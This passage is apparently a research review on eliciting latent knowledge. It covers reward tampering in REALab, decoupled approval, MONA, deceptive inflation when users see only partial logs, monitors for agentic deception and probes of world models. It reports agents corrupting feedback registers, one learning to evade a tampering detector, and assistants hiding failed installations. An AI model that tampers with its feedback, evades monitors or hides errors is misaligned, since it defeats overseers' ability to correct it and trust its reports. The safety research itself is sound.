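In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in a three-dimensional world. The agent has a first-person view and walks around rooms collecting apples. An ordinary simulator passes the agent its reward through a private channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, all feedback instead reaches the agent through *registers*, physical objects that it can push, carry or throw.

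The main kind of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base starts at position 0. To store a reward of 3, the simulator puts the offset block at position 3, and the agent reads 3. If the agent drags the offset block to 50, it reads 50 until the next write puts the block back. If it drags the base to −20 instead, the error persists, because each write still places the offset block relative to the base's original position. From then on, every reward of 3 reads as 23.

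A *meter* measures something in the true state of the simulation, such as how many apples the agent has collected, and stores the result in a register that the agent cannot read. A *feedback provider* stands in for the supervisor. It has access to the meters and the agent's observations, and it writes its verdict to a register that the agent reads.

Kumar and colleagues describe the arrangement mathematically as a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their version adds a query, a reply and a way for the reply to go wrong. One step runs as follows:

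1. In state *S*ₜ the agent takes an action *A*ₜ and sends the feedback provider a query *K*ₜ, such as "how good would this action be?"
2. The provider replies with the true feedback, *D* = *δ*(*S*ₜ, *K*ₜ).
3. The world moves to its next state, and the agent receives *c*(*S*ₜ₊₁, *K*ₜ, *D*), where *c* is the *corruption function*. If nobody has disturbed the register, this equals *D*.
4. The experimenter adds the true reward *r*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ) to a total that the agent never sees.

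The model extends one from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an agent cannot learn the true reward if any corruption at all is possible. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at each step. The paper's example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Without further assumptions, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. Similarly, the direct translator and the human simulator tie because two different accounts of the truth fit all the feedback.

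In REALab, a feedback provider with meters knows the truth, but its verdict is corrupted on the way to the agent, whereas the vault's labeler is mistaken from the start. Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't affect the agent if it receives the same feedback. That is true for an agent learning how to act, but the difference matters a good deal when testing a reporter, because a labeler whose errors come from what it sees makes mistakes that a reporter can learn to predict from the observations.

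### Separating the rating from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a method of removing the incentive to tamper. The supervisor gives *approval*, a rating that accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the immediate rating. Normally the supervisor rates the action the agent just took, so an action that corrupts the register also corrupts its own rating. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and receives a rating of the other.

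An invented example shows why this helps. The correct rating is 1 for gathering apples and 0 for grabbing the register, but grabbing it adds 100 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action taken, grabbing scores 100 and gathering scores 1. Now suppose the agent independently picks one action to take and one to ask about, each with a 50% chance of being gathering or grabbing. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just grabbed the register, so the rating is inflated by 50 on average. Gathering then averages 51 and grabbing 50, so training favours gathering.

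In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the feedback register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
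| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row could gain nothing from the registers, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact. Decoupled approval came down to the same level. In a second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, the figure fell from 26% to 12%. Most figures average only two training runs, but the gap between the first two rows and the other three is too large for the small number of runs to matter much.

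The agents that received approval for the action taken picked up a register when gathering apples brought them next to one, but they did not go looking for registers.

The most worrying result concerns the tampering detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, and it caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. They then used it to penalise an agent during training and to end any episode in which it was more than 50% confident of tampering. The agent eventually learned to evade the detector by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector that catches all the tampering people have already seen can therefore fail once an agent trains against it. A reporter whose answers decide which plans the vault carries out is in the same situation.

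Decoupled approval avoids this contest, but its guarantee assumes that corruption shifts all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues say many realistic forms of corruption break this assumption, and a photograph over a lens is one of them. A supervisor who wrongly believes the diamond is safe will rate "chase the thief" too low and "stand down" too high, so the errors don't cancel.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the short-sighted half of the idea. In their gridworld, Camera Dropbox, the agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can use a block to obstruct the camera and then score twice. The two moves earn the full reward only together, so the agent has to plan ahead. MONA optimises each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the outcome. Blocking the camera therefore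 earns nothing from the later double score. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the trick and those trained with MONA did not, although neither the overseer nor the training method could detect it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. A reporter that answers a question with whatever the labeler believes cheats in the same way, so short-sighted training offers no obvious protection against a human simulator.

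### Tampering that does not pay

Two papers from November 2026 found agents that tampered even though it lowered their reward. Both use DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) rewards agents for relieving simulated internal needs and adds an action that relieves those needs directly. With this action available, agents fetched the key in 73–92% of episodes but unlocked the door in only 14–17%. Their simulated needs stayed low throughout, but they did poorly even by the measure they trained on, earning a total reward of 0.694–0.723 when the best solutions in the same rooms earned at least 1.462. The easy source of reward probably left little pressure to find a better one.

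In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all 20 training runs solved the task when the shortcut was unavailable, but only 4 of 20 solved it when the shortcut was available. Late in training, the agents used the tampering action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected of an agent choosing at random. By a simple count, a random agent would appear to tamper more than the trained agents, so the paper relies mainly on the drop in task performance. Kumar and colleagues had warned of the same difficulty in REALab, where they had no principled way to distinguish active tampering from carelessness. They advised comparing both corruption and performance with those of a baseline agent.

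### Feedback from people who see part of the state

Lang and colleagues use their overestimation and underestimation errors, which can score a vault test, to prove the effects of feedback based on partial observations. Their agent sees the full state, but the person judging it sees only observations. The person forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever episode seems better under that belief. Let *J*(π) be the average true value of the episodes that a policy π produces, and let *J*obs(π) be the average value the person believes they have. With unlimited feedback, standard training from human preferences maximises *J*obs.

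Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and its *J*obs is also higher. It looks better partly because the person is more mistaken in its favour.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower but its *J* is also lower. It pays a real cost to correct an unfairly bad impression.

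Their theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. In these cases, a policy that is best by *J*obs but not by *J* must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by *J* but not by *J*obs.

For any policy, *J*obs − *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the first policy than for the second, because the first has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J*. So the first policy has either a higher overestimation error, which together with its higher *J*obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which together with its lower *J* is overjustification.

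One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. After installing a graphics driver, it can try to install a second package, CUDA, with error messages either shown or suppressed, or it can skip CUDA. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user won't know to fix it, and skipping is worth 0. If the log does not mention CUDA, the user thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the step. Such a log therefore seems to the user to be worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

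| Choice | True average value (*J*) | Value to the user (*J*obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Install, errors shown | (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Install, errors hidden | (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 | (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −1 |

Training on the user's feedback selects the second row. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, against 0 for honest installation, so this is deceptive inflation. If the user estimates the chance of hidden failure at above 50%, an empty log seems worse to them than a visible error, and training selects the honest choice instead. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their version and used a simulated user to train agents on either side of it. The agents switched exactly where the theory predicted.

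The other example shows overjustification, which results from too much suspicion. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the user assumes that no output means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long reports that the user would rather not read.

If the designer knows exactly what the person believes on seeing each observation, training can account for those beliefs. Training with this correction found the best policy in three of four small trials, and uncorrected training found it in none. Even then, some ambiguity can remain, because feedback cannot distinguish the values of two outcomes that always look the same. Lang and colleagues suggest that letting the person question the agent about what happened would help, and they note that this leads back to eliciting latent knowledge.

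*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work by modelling a person's beliefs about relevant features of an episode, which is more practical than modelling beliefs about every detail of the state. Its guarantee holds only if the belief model is broad enough to include the person's actual beliefs. If the designer wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, training recovers only how good the episode looked to them. The paper notes that weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, also works without this guarantee and relies on the strong model's natural tendencies to lead it to the truth anyway. The baseline strategy for ELK depends on much the same hope.

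### Adding a monitor

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the theory of Lang and colleagues by adding a second player. An evaluator sees part of the episode and rewards the agent. A *monitor*, also a language model, then reads the whole episode and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A fixed *verifier* checks the claim. It gives the monitor *c* points for describing a deception that the record supports, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −*c* for anything else. The monitor trains to maximise this score, and the agent loses *λ* times the score from its reward.

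Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium of the game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor under two conditions. An honest policy must be among the truly best ones, and every deceptive policy's expected penalty must exceed the extra benefit it gets from the evaluator's errors. In the CUDA example, that benefit is 1.5. If *c* is 1 and the monitor exposes every hidden failure, deception incurs a penalty of *λ* in half of the episodes, so any *λ* above 3 satisfies the second condition. However, any *λ* above 1 would already make hiding errors unprofitable in this example, because hiding them appears only 0.5 better than honesty.

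The monitor still does best by being accurate when the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as the verifier's average error on any claim is below *c*/2, because a correct claim always scores at least *c* points more than an incorrect one. The penalty must then be large enough to allow for those errors.

Li and colleagues trained agents based on small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) in role-playing scenarios, question answering with a search tool, and a simulated online shop. Their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in the role-play. It also raised the rate of honest task success by 15.3% in the search task and 39.8% in the shop. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

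The monitor is the closest thing in these studies to a reporter, since it is trained to make true statements about what happened. But both the monitor and the verifier that checks its claims use the full record of the episode. In the vault, this would mean giving the monitor the simulator's log. The method suits cases where the evidence exists but nobody has time to read it, whereas ELK concerns cases where the only trace of the theft may be in the predictor's activations.

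### From tampering to reporting

Most of these experiments measure how an agent behaves when false feedback can raise its reward. They don't train a reporter to answer questions about the world, and an agent's behavior is a poor guide to how a reporter attached to it would answer. The REALab agent carries off a register, but a reporter might be able to read correctly from its internal state that it had collected no apples. An agent trained by decoupled approval might not tamper with the registers, yet a reporter attached to it might repeat whatever they displayed.

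REALab could be adapted to test whether a reporter learns to be a direct translator or a human simulator. An experimenter would train a predictor on the agent's first-person views and register readings, then train a reporter to answer "Did the agent just collect an apple?" The labeler would see only the register and answer yes whenever its number was positive. Training episodes would come from agents that never touched the register's blocks, so all the labels would be correct. In the test episodes, an agent would carry the register around an empty room. A direct translator would answer no, and a human simulator would answer yes. The experimenter could check their answers against REALab's own count of collected apples, which would be stored outside the simulated world so that agents couldn't alter it.

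Episodes from agents trained to tamper, like those in the existing experiments, would make such a test harder. A designer who scripts every theft can include only tricks they thought of, and a reporter may learn to recognise those. Nobody scripted the agent that spun between two blocks to get past the detector. Including such episodes would show whether a reporter still answers truthfully about tricks its makers did not anticipate.

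## Do models trained in simulated worlds know what the camera does not show?

A reporter can reveal a theft only if the predictor has encoded it. Probes so far have found that networks encode what is in view precisely, sometimes to within a pixel or two. They encode what has gone out of sight much less reliably, and how reliably depends a good deal on whether retaining that information ever helped them predict something.

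### Training and scoring a state probe

A state probe learns to predict a logged fact *y*, such as the diamond's position, from the predictor's saved activations *z*, while the predictor's weights stay fixed. A linear probe predicts *y* as *ŷ* = *w*·*z* + *b*, and ordinary regression finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize the squared error. For a yes-or-no fact, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also predict facts that the activations encode nonlinearly.

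The experimenter has to hold out whole episodes for scoring, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical. For a numerical fact the usual score is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *ȳ* is the average of *y*. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. If the diamond's position along a shelf has a variance of 100 square centimetres and the probe's mean squared error is 4, *R*² is 0.96.

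The predictor computes its activations from frames and actions alone, so a probe measures only how easily one kind of readout can extract a fact that those inputs already contain.

This matters in a disagreement about video generators. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate physically possible clips from impossible ones. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on the internal states of the best of three models, but only 50%, which is chance, on the compressed video that the models take as input. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the models build this knowledge themselves and "know more than they show".

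*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) used a fixed calculation to measure how much each small region changes between frames in the compressed video of one such model. A linear readout of these measurements picked the impossible clip in 78% of pairs. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, so 78% and 81% are not comparable, but the information was clearly already in the input.

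Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge in models that generate human movement from text. These models produce a running estimate of the finished movement, and Ghorbani tuned the readouts of that estimate as carefully as the readouts of the layers. With both tuned, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the prediction of balance and flight by at most 0.01. The only clear exception was predicting how fast a jumping body falls, where adding a layer raised *R*² by about 0.08 early in generation.

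In a vault test, the comparison probe on the raw frames and actions needs as much tuning as the probe on the activations. Otherwise, a gap between their scores may reflect only the difference in tuning.

### Objects in plain view

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on several simulated tasks, including Push-T, in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block around a flat arena. An encoder compresses each image into 192 numbers. A predictor then estimates the next image's 192 numbers from the recent ones and the actions. The model receives no coordinates, yet a linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.986 with the block's logged location and 0.902 with its angle. An MLP probe reached 0.999 and 0.990.

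In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained their own MLP probe on the released model's embeddings. In images 224 pixels wide, the median error was 1.2 pixels for the block's position, 1.3 degrees for its angle and 2.3 pixels for the agent's position. When only the block moved, it took 52 of about 101 active dimensions to capture 90% of the change in the embedding, and the direction of that change turned as the block moved further. This probably explains why the MLP did better than a linear probe, which reads each coordinate along one fixed direction.

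These scores are excellent, but the block is in full view. The encoder also processes one image at a time, so its 192 numbers could not record a diamond hidden behind a photograph. Any memory of the diamond would have to come from the predictor, which receives several past embeddings. Results like these can calibrate a vault test by showing that a network can encode positions precisely and that a probe can read them.

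### Objects out of sight

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a vault test, which probed a model called FloWM in a simulated room. Six coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls while an agent moves about with a camera that has a 60-degree view. FloWM receives 70 frames, then 70 further actions without any frames. Its memory is five copies of a top-down grid of 33 by 33 cells around the agent. One copy stands still and the others each shift one cell per step in one of four directions, so the moving copies carry a block's features along while it is out of view.

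McMillen and Yilmaz compared a linear probe, which scores each cell from that cell's own features, with a convolutional network that takes in the whole grid. The task was to identify the exact cell that held each block at each of the last 70 steps. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

| Probe | Adjustable numbers per colour | Blocks inside the camera's field | Blocks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
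| Single-cell | 1,282 | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional | 7.06 million | 96.5% | 88.6% |

The larger probe is more than half the size of FloWM, which has 12.8 million parameters. About a quarter of the probe's successes outside the camera's field of view needed neighbouring cells or a nonlinear combination of features, so McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the probe computes part of the answer.

This makes it hard to say what FloWM "knew" about a hidden block. In a vault test, it seems fair to use a probe no more powerful than the reporter. If only a seven-million-parameter probe can find the diamond, a thousand-parameter reporter may be wrong simply because it is too small.

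With the larger probe, FloWM's accuracy for blocks outside the field was 96% shortly after the last sighting and still 82% after 100 steps or more. But its memory depended on the kind of movement. When blocks moved diagonally, which none of the five copies does, the released model kept track of 3.5% of those outside the field. Fine-tuning on varied movement raised this only to 11.0%. A reporter would therefore have almost nothing to translate about a thief who walked diagonally out of the room.

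A fact can also be available in one part of a model and missing from another. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a model trained on natural video, on simple rendered scenes. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a clip into features, and its predictor fills in features for the hidden parts. In one scene, a box closes over a ball. For the next 3.5 seconds, a linear probe on the encoder's features for the box detected the ball with 0.91–1.00 accuracy.

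Xie and Alanwar then had the box open, hid its interior from the encoder and had the predictor fill it in. In scenes with a ball in the box, the encoder's probe found the ball in the predictor's output 2% of the time after about half a second, and never after longer delays. A new probe, fitted to the predictor's output, could still distinguish these scenes from ones without a ball in the box almost perfectly. The output therefore retained some information about the ball's history, but the model did not predict a ball in the box. Finding the ball in the encoder's output alone would not meet ARC's standard for knowing better, which requires the model to predict better because of the fact.

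Hidden facts can also be about other agents. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. The recordings did not include the agent's current subgoal, but linear probes could decode it from layers deep in the network. The probes did worse on versions of the network with more than 100,000 training steps, so an experimenter should probe the same version that the reporter will read.

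There is also a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to model their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that an approximate model of the world can be recovered from any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, even if the agent sees only part of the state. A probe is still needed because the theorem is about how the world works, not where a particular diamond is now. The paper also notes that some worlds are so hard to observe that an agent might never find out where it is. It leaves open what happens when an agent's goals are only about observations, as in the vault example.

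### Beliefs about uncertain facts

Often the observations do not settle the hidden fact, and even an ideal predictor can only assign it a probability. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small language model on more than two million simulated poker hands. An MLP probe identified the rank of a player's hand with about 98% accuracy. That rank follows from cards in the model's input, and the probe did well from the earliest layer, so the probe may have computed some ranks itself. When the model's input included only one player's private cards, a probe's estimate of that player's chance of winning correlated with the simulated chance at just 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

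A fairer target for such a probe is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Suppose an observer gives a theft a 50% chance, then hears an alarm that sounds in 80% of thefts and on 20% of nights without one. The probability of theft rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. A predictor that encodes 80% has made no mistake even if the diamond is safe, but a probe that accepts only the logged state as correct would count the 80% as an error.

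Experiments on belief states mostly use a *hidden Markov model*, a simulated process that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For each symbol *x*, a table *T*(*x*) gives the probability of emitting *x* and moving to each possible next state, given the current state. If the row *η* lists the current probability of each hidden state, the new belief after seeing *x* is *η* *T*(*x*), rescaled to add up to 1. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that a linear probe can recover these beliefs from the activations of a small transformer trained on such symbols.

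In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same in six ordinary language models that had not trained on the processes. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 processes and probed its activations over the last 5,000. The best layer's *R*² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, while probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs scored very low.

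Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the models might encode only next-letter probabilities. In one family of processes, these probabilities determine the belief exactly, so no linear probe could separate the two. In two other families, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could explain. The vault needs the same check, since a predictor might encode only what the next frame will look like.

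### From presence to use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a model's later layers may never use the information a probe reads, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the fact. In a simulated vault, for example, the probe might be detecting the noise of a ladder.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, whether probes could read the count from activations did not reliably indicate whether those activations affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations in the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these parts, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

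Interventions on activations test for use directly. Balcells and colleagues fitted a regression from beliefs to activations, which gives a typical point *e*(*η*) in activation space for each belief *η*. They then changed the model's activations while it was running, in two ways:

- *Steering* adds *e*(target) − *e*(current) to the activations, which changes the belief and leaves everything else alone.
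- *Patching* replaces the activations with *e*(target).

Doing this in the last third of the layers, over the last ten letters, moved the model's predictions towards those implied by the inserted belief. The new predictions were about as close to the correct probabilities as the untouched model's predictions usually are. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, used a more selective edit. They trained transformers on the joint output of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an *R*² of at least 0.992, which they treat as only correlational evidence. They then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief, although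 the edit did not work well for every process they tried. In a vault, a similar edit might change the predictor's belief about the diamond without changing its belief about the guard.

Balcells and colleagues concede that their edits might work only through the part of a belief that fixes the next letter. A vault test can avoid this problem because, while a photograph covers the lens, the next frame is the same whether or not the diamond is there. During that time, the experimenter can change "there" to "gone" in the activations. If the predicted frames stay the same while the photograph is in place but show an empty pedestal after it falls, the predictor uses the hidden fact. As a control, the experimenter can make an equally large change in a random direction.

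Researchers can also delete a fact from the activations and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the fact, because the deletion may be incomplete. Bhosikar and colleagues found that after they used the best linear method to erase the block's position and angle from LeWorldModel's activations, nonlinear methods could still read them.

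### The lazy predictor

A predictor can sometimes predict every frame without tracking whether the diamond has been stolen. *Is ELK enough?*, an online essay, describes a plan that permanently tampers with every sensor, so that from then on they show what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. The real diamond can no longer affect any frame. An efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same internal variable for the diamond in the fake feed, which behaves just as the real diamond would have. A direct translator would then find only the fake feed's diamond in the predictor's state, and would answer that the diamond is in the vault whether or not a thief had taken the real one.

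The essay claims only that such a predictor would be accurate and take somewhat less compute to run, not that it is likely. Its answer would be false but would not contradict anything the model knew. A state probe trained on the diamond's true position should reveal the problem, because it would do well while the camera works and fail once the feed is fake.

One remedy is to ask the predictor whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must represent the tampering, since it can safely ignore the real diamond only if the fake feed will last. The essay then gives a harder case, in which the plan builds a second AI, smarter than the predictor, that will keep the sensors looking normal by means the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor need not work out whether this involves tampering, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper. The essay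 raises the concern that such cases may go on indefinitely, each requiring somebody to think of the right question beforehand.

A commenter replies that an AI cannot exploit a fact it does not know. This is reassuring only if the part that chooses the plan lacks the fact whenever the part that predicts the footage does, and in the vault example the two parts may be separate. The commenter prefers a single network in which the planner, the predictor and the reporter share layers, so that any information the planner uses is also available to the reporter.

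### Making the diamond matter to a later frame

We can calculate how much training favours tracking the diamond. Suppose a photograph covers the lens, and the thief steals the diamond half the time while the vault stops the theft the other half. The predictor can work out which happened from the motor commands, though this takes extra computation. We measure prediction error in bits, so if the predictor gave probability *P* to the outcome that occurred, its error is −log₂ *P*.

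If the photograph never falls, every later frame is the same in both cases. The predictor that tracks what the camera does not show then makes the same predictions as the one that doesn't, so tracking does not reduce prediction error.

Now suppose the photograph falls in 10% of episodes and exposes the pedestal. The lazy predictor gives "empty" and "diamond" a probability of ½ each and pays 1 bit. The tracking predictor pays nothing. In the other 90% of episodes they do equally well, so tracking saves 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bit per episode on average. More generally, if the photograph falls with probability *q* and the theft succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of whether the photograph falls, the saving is

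*q* × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)].

If thefts succeed 90% of the time, the saving drops to 0.047 bits, because a predictor that always guesses success is usually right. If only one training episode in 20 contains a covered lens, the original saving of 0.1 bits drops to 0.005 bits per training episode. A network with limited capacity may well use that capacity for something else.

A designer must therefore make sure that hidden facts have visible effects later on, and the details matter:

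- The photograph should fall at random. If only crooked photographs fall, the predictor can track the diamond behind those and ignore it behind the straight ones.
- It should sometimes expose a diamond and sometimes an empty pedestal. If it falls only after successful thefts, "falling photograph, empty pedestal" is all the predictor has to learn.
- It should fall within the stretch of footage that the predictor trains on. A photograph that falls at frame 150 does nothing for a predictor trained on clips of 100 frames.
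- The reporter should read the predictor's state while more frames are still due, since training gives a network no reason to keep a fact beyond the last frame it could affect.

The test episodes can end with the photograph still in place, so the labeler stays fooled. Tracking the diamond is still useful to the predictor, because it cannot predict whether the photograph will stay up.

Xie and Alanwar's training experiments support this advice. They trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. Before this training, the predictor's output for the opened box was closer to a scene with the ball than to one without it in at most 17% of cases. After training, this rose to 100%, while the rate for boxes that had never held a ball stayed at 0–2%. Training on similar scenes without the task of filling in an opened box left the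 rate for boxes containing a ball at 18% or less.

They also show what happens when the hidden object is never removed during training. They added a coin to real footage of hands and trained a predictor on clips in which the hand either closed over the coin or never held one. In testing, it predicted that the reopened hand would show the coin in 75% of clips where the coin was still there and in 100% of clips where somebody had removed it before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand that once held a coin will show one when it reopens. A later model, whose training also included removed coins, did not make this mistake on eight new clips. Its training differed in other ways too, including changes to the encoder, so the removed coins may not explain all of the improvement.

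## When does training on a labeler's answers produce a copy of the labeler?

Training can produce a human simulator in two ways. If some labels are wrong in ways the reporter can predict, copying the labeler's mistakes lowers the training loss. If every label is right, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same training loss, and the biases of the training procedure determine which one it produces. Better labels can prevent the first problem but not the second.

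### How many wrong labels does it take?

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the tie because they are more hopeful about correcting wrong labels. For instance, a second AI could point out how a labeler's confident judgement might be mistaken. They also argue that a procedure that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect will still favour it when a few are wrong, so it makes sense to look for such a procedure first.

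An example with invented numbers shows how the two routes interact. Suppose training minimises the total loss over all examples plus a penalty that depends on the kind of reporter, and the penalty is 50 points lower for the direct translator. If each mislabelled swap adds 2 points to the direct translator's loss, training favours the human simulator once there are more than 25 such swaps, however many correct labels there are. If the penalty is lower for the human simulator, training favours it even without mislabelled swaps.

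### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues formalized both routes as theorems using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. The nodes represent facts about the world, an AI's decisions, and the reward the AI trains on. An arrow into a decision means the AI has the information from the node at the arrow's start when it decides.

Their running example is an AI that reads a weather report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and gives an answer *D* to a question about the weather. Whether the sun was shining, *Y*, affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers see the same report as the AI, so *Y* cannot directly affect the reward. The AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but the developers cannot observe this to check its answer.

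An *intervention* is a change of circumstances that replaces the probabilities of one or more variables. For example, the reports might start to come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it gets the highest possible expected reward under every such change. If the gauge jams and the developers check wind answers against a second weather station, a robustly capable agent will infer the wind from the other measurements instead of repeating "no wind".

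An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy can make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards coincide when an agent's observations settle the question and the agent is capable enough to use them. Developers who could always reward truthful answers would then also be rewarding honest ones.

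### When copying a mistake pays

The developers can reward only what their evaluator, *E*, believes. The evaluator is the equivalent of the labeler, and the agent earns 1 if *D* matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Let *x* be everything the agent observes, including the question. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if

argmax *P*(*E* = *y* | *x*) ≠ argmax *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*),

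where argmax picks the most probable value of *y*. The agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer then differs from its best guess about the truth. The first theorem holds that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an *evaluation simulator*, the general name that Friedl and colleagues give to the human simulator. The proof is short: matching the evaluator earns the reward, so an agent that earns as much as possible must match the evaluator even when it knows better.

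Suppose that warm, dry, windy days are always overcast, but the evaluator calls them sunny 80% of the time. The agent gets an average reward of 0.8 for answering "sunny" and 0.2 for answering "overcast". If the evaluator instead knew the truth but slipped at random on 10% of days, the truthful answer would get 0.9. In a yes-or-no question, copying a mistake increases the agent's average reward only if the agent can tell that the evaluator is more likely than not to make it. People's mistakes are less regular than those of a scripted labeler in a vault test, which makes the same mistake every time a perfect photograph covers the lens. The agent can therefore learn to copy the scripted labeler's wrong answer on every mislabelled swap that the predictor has registered.

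The theorem is narrower than it first sounds because the full version, in the appendix, requires the agent to do as well as possible only under the conditions seen in training. An agent could meet that requirement by copying the evaluator on the questions the evaluator gets wrong and answering honestly on the rest. The proof therefore shows that some dishonesty benefits the agent, but not how many questions it would answer dishonestly.

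Real networks also fall short of the best possible score, so in weak-to-strong generalisation a student model can be more accurate than the weaker teacher that labelled its examples. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed simple models and found three ways this can happen. First, if the teacher was not discouraged enough from fitting every detail, a student that is discouraged more strongly can correct for this. Second, a student can do better if the solutions it favours resemble the truth more closely than the teacher's do. Third, the student can learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and draw on its earlier training for the hard ones.

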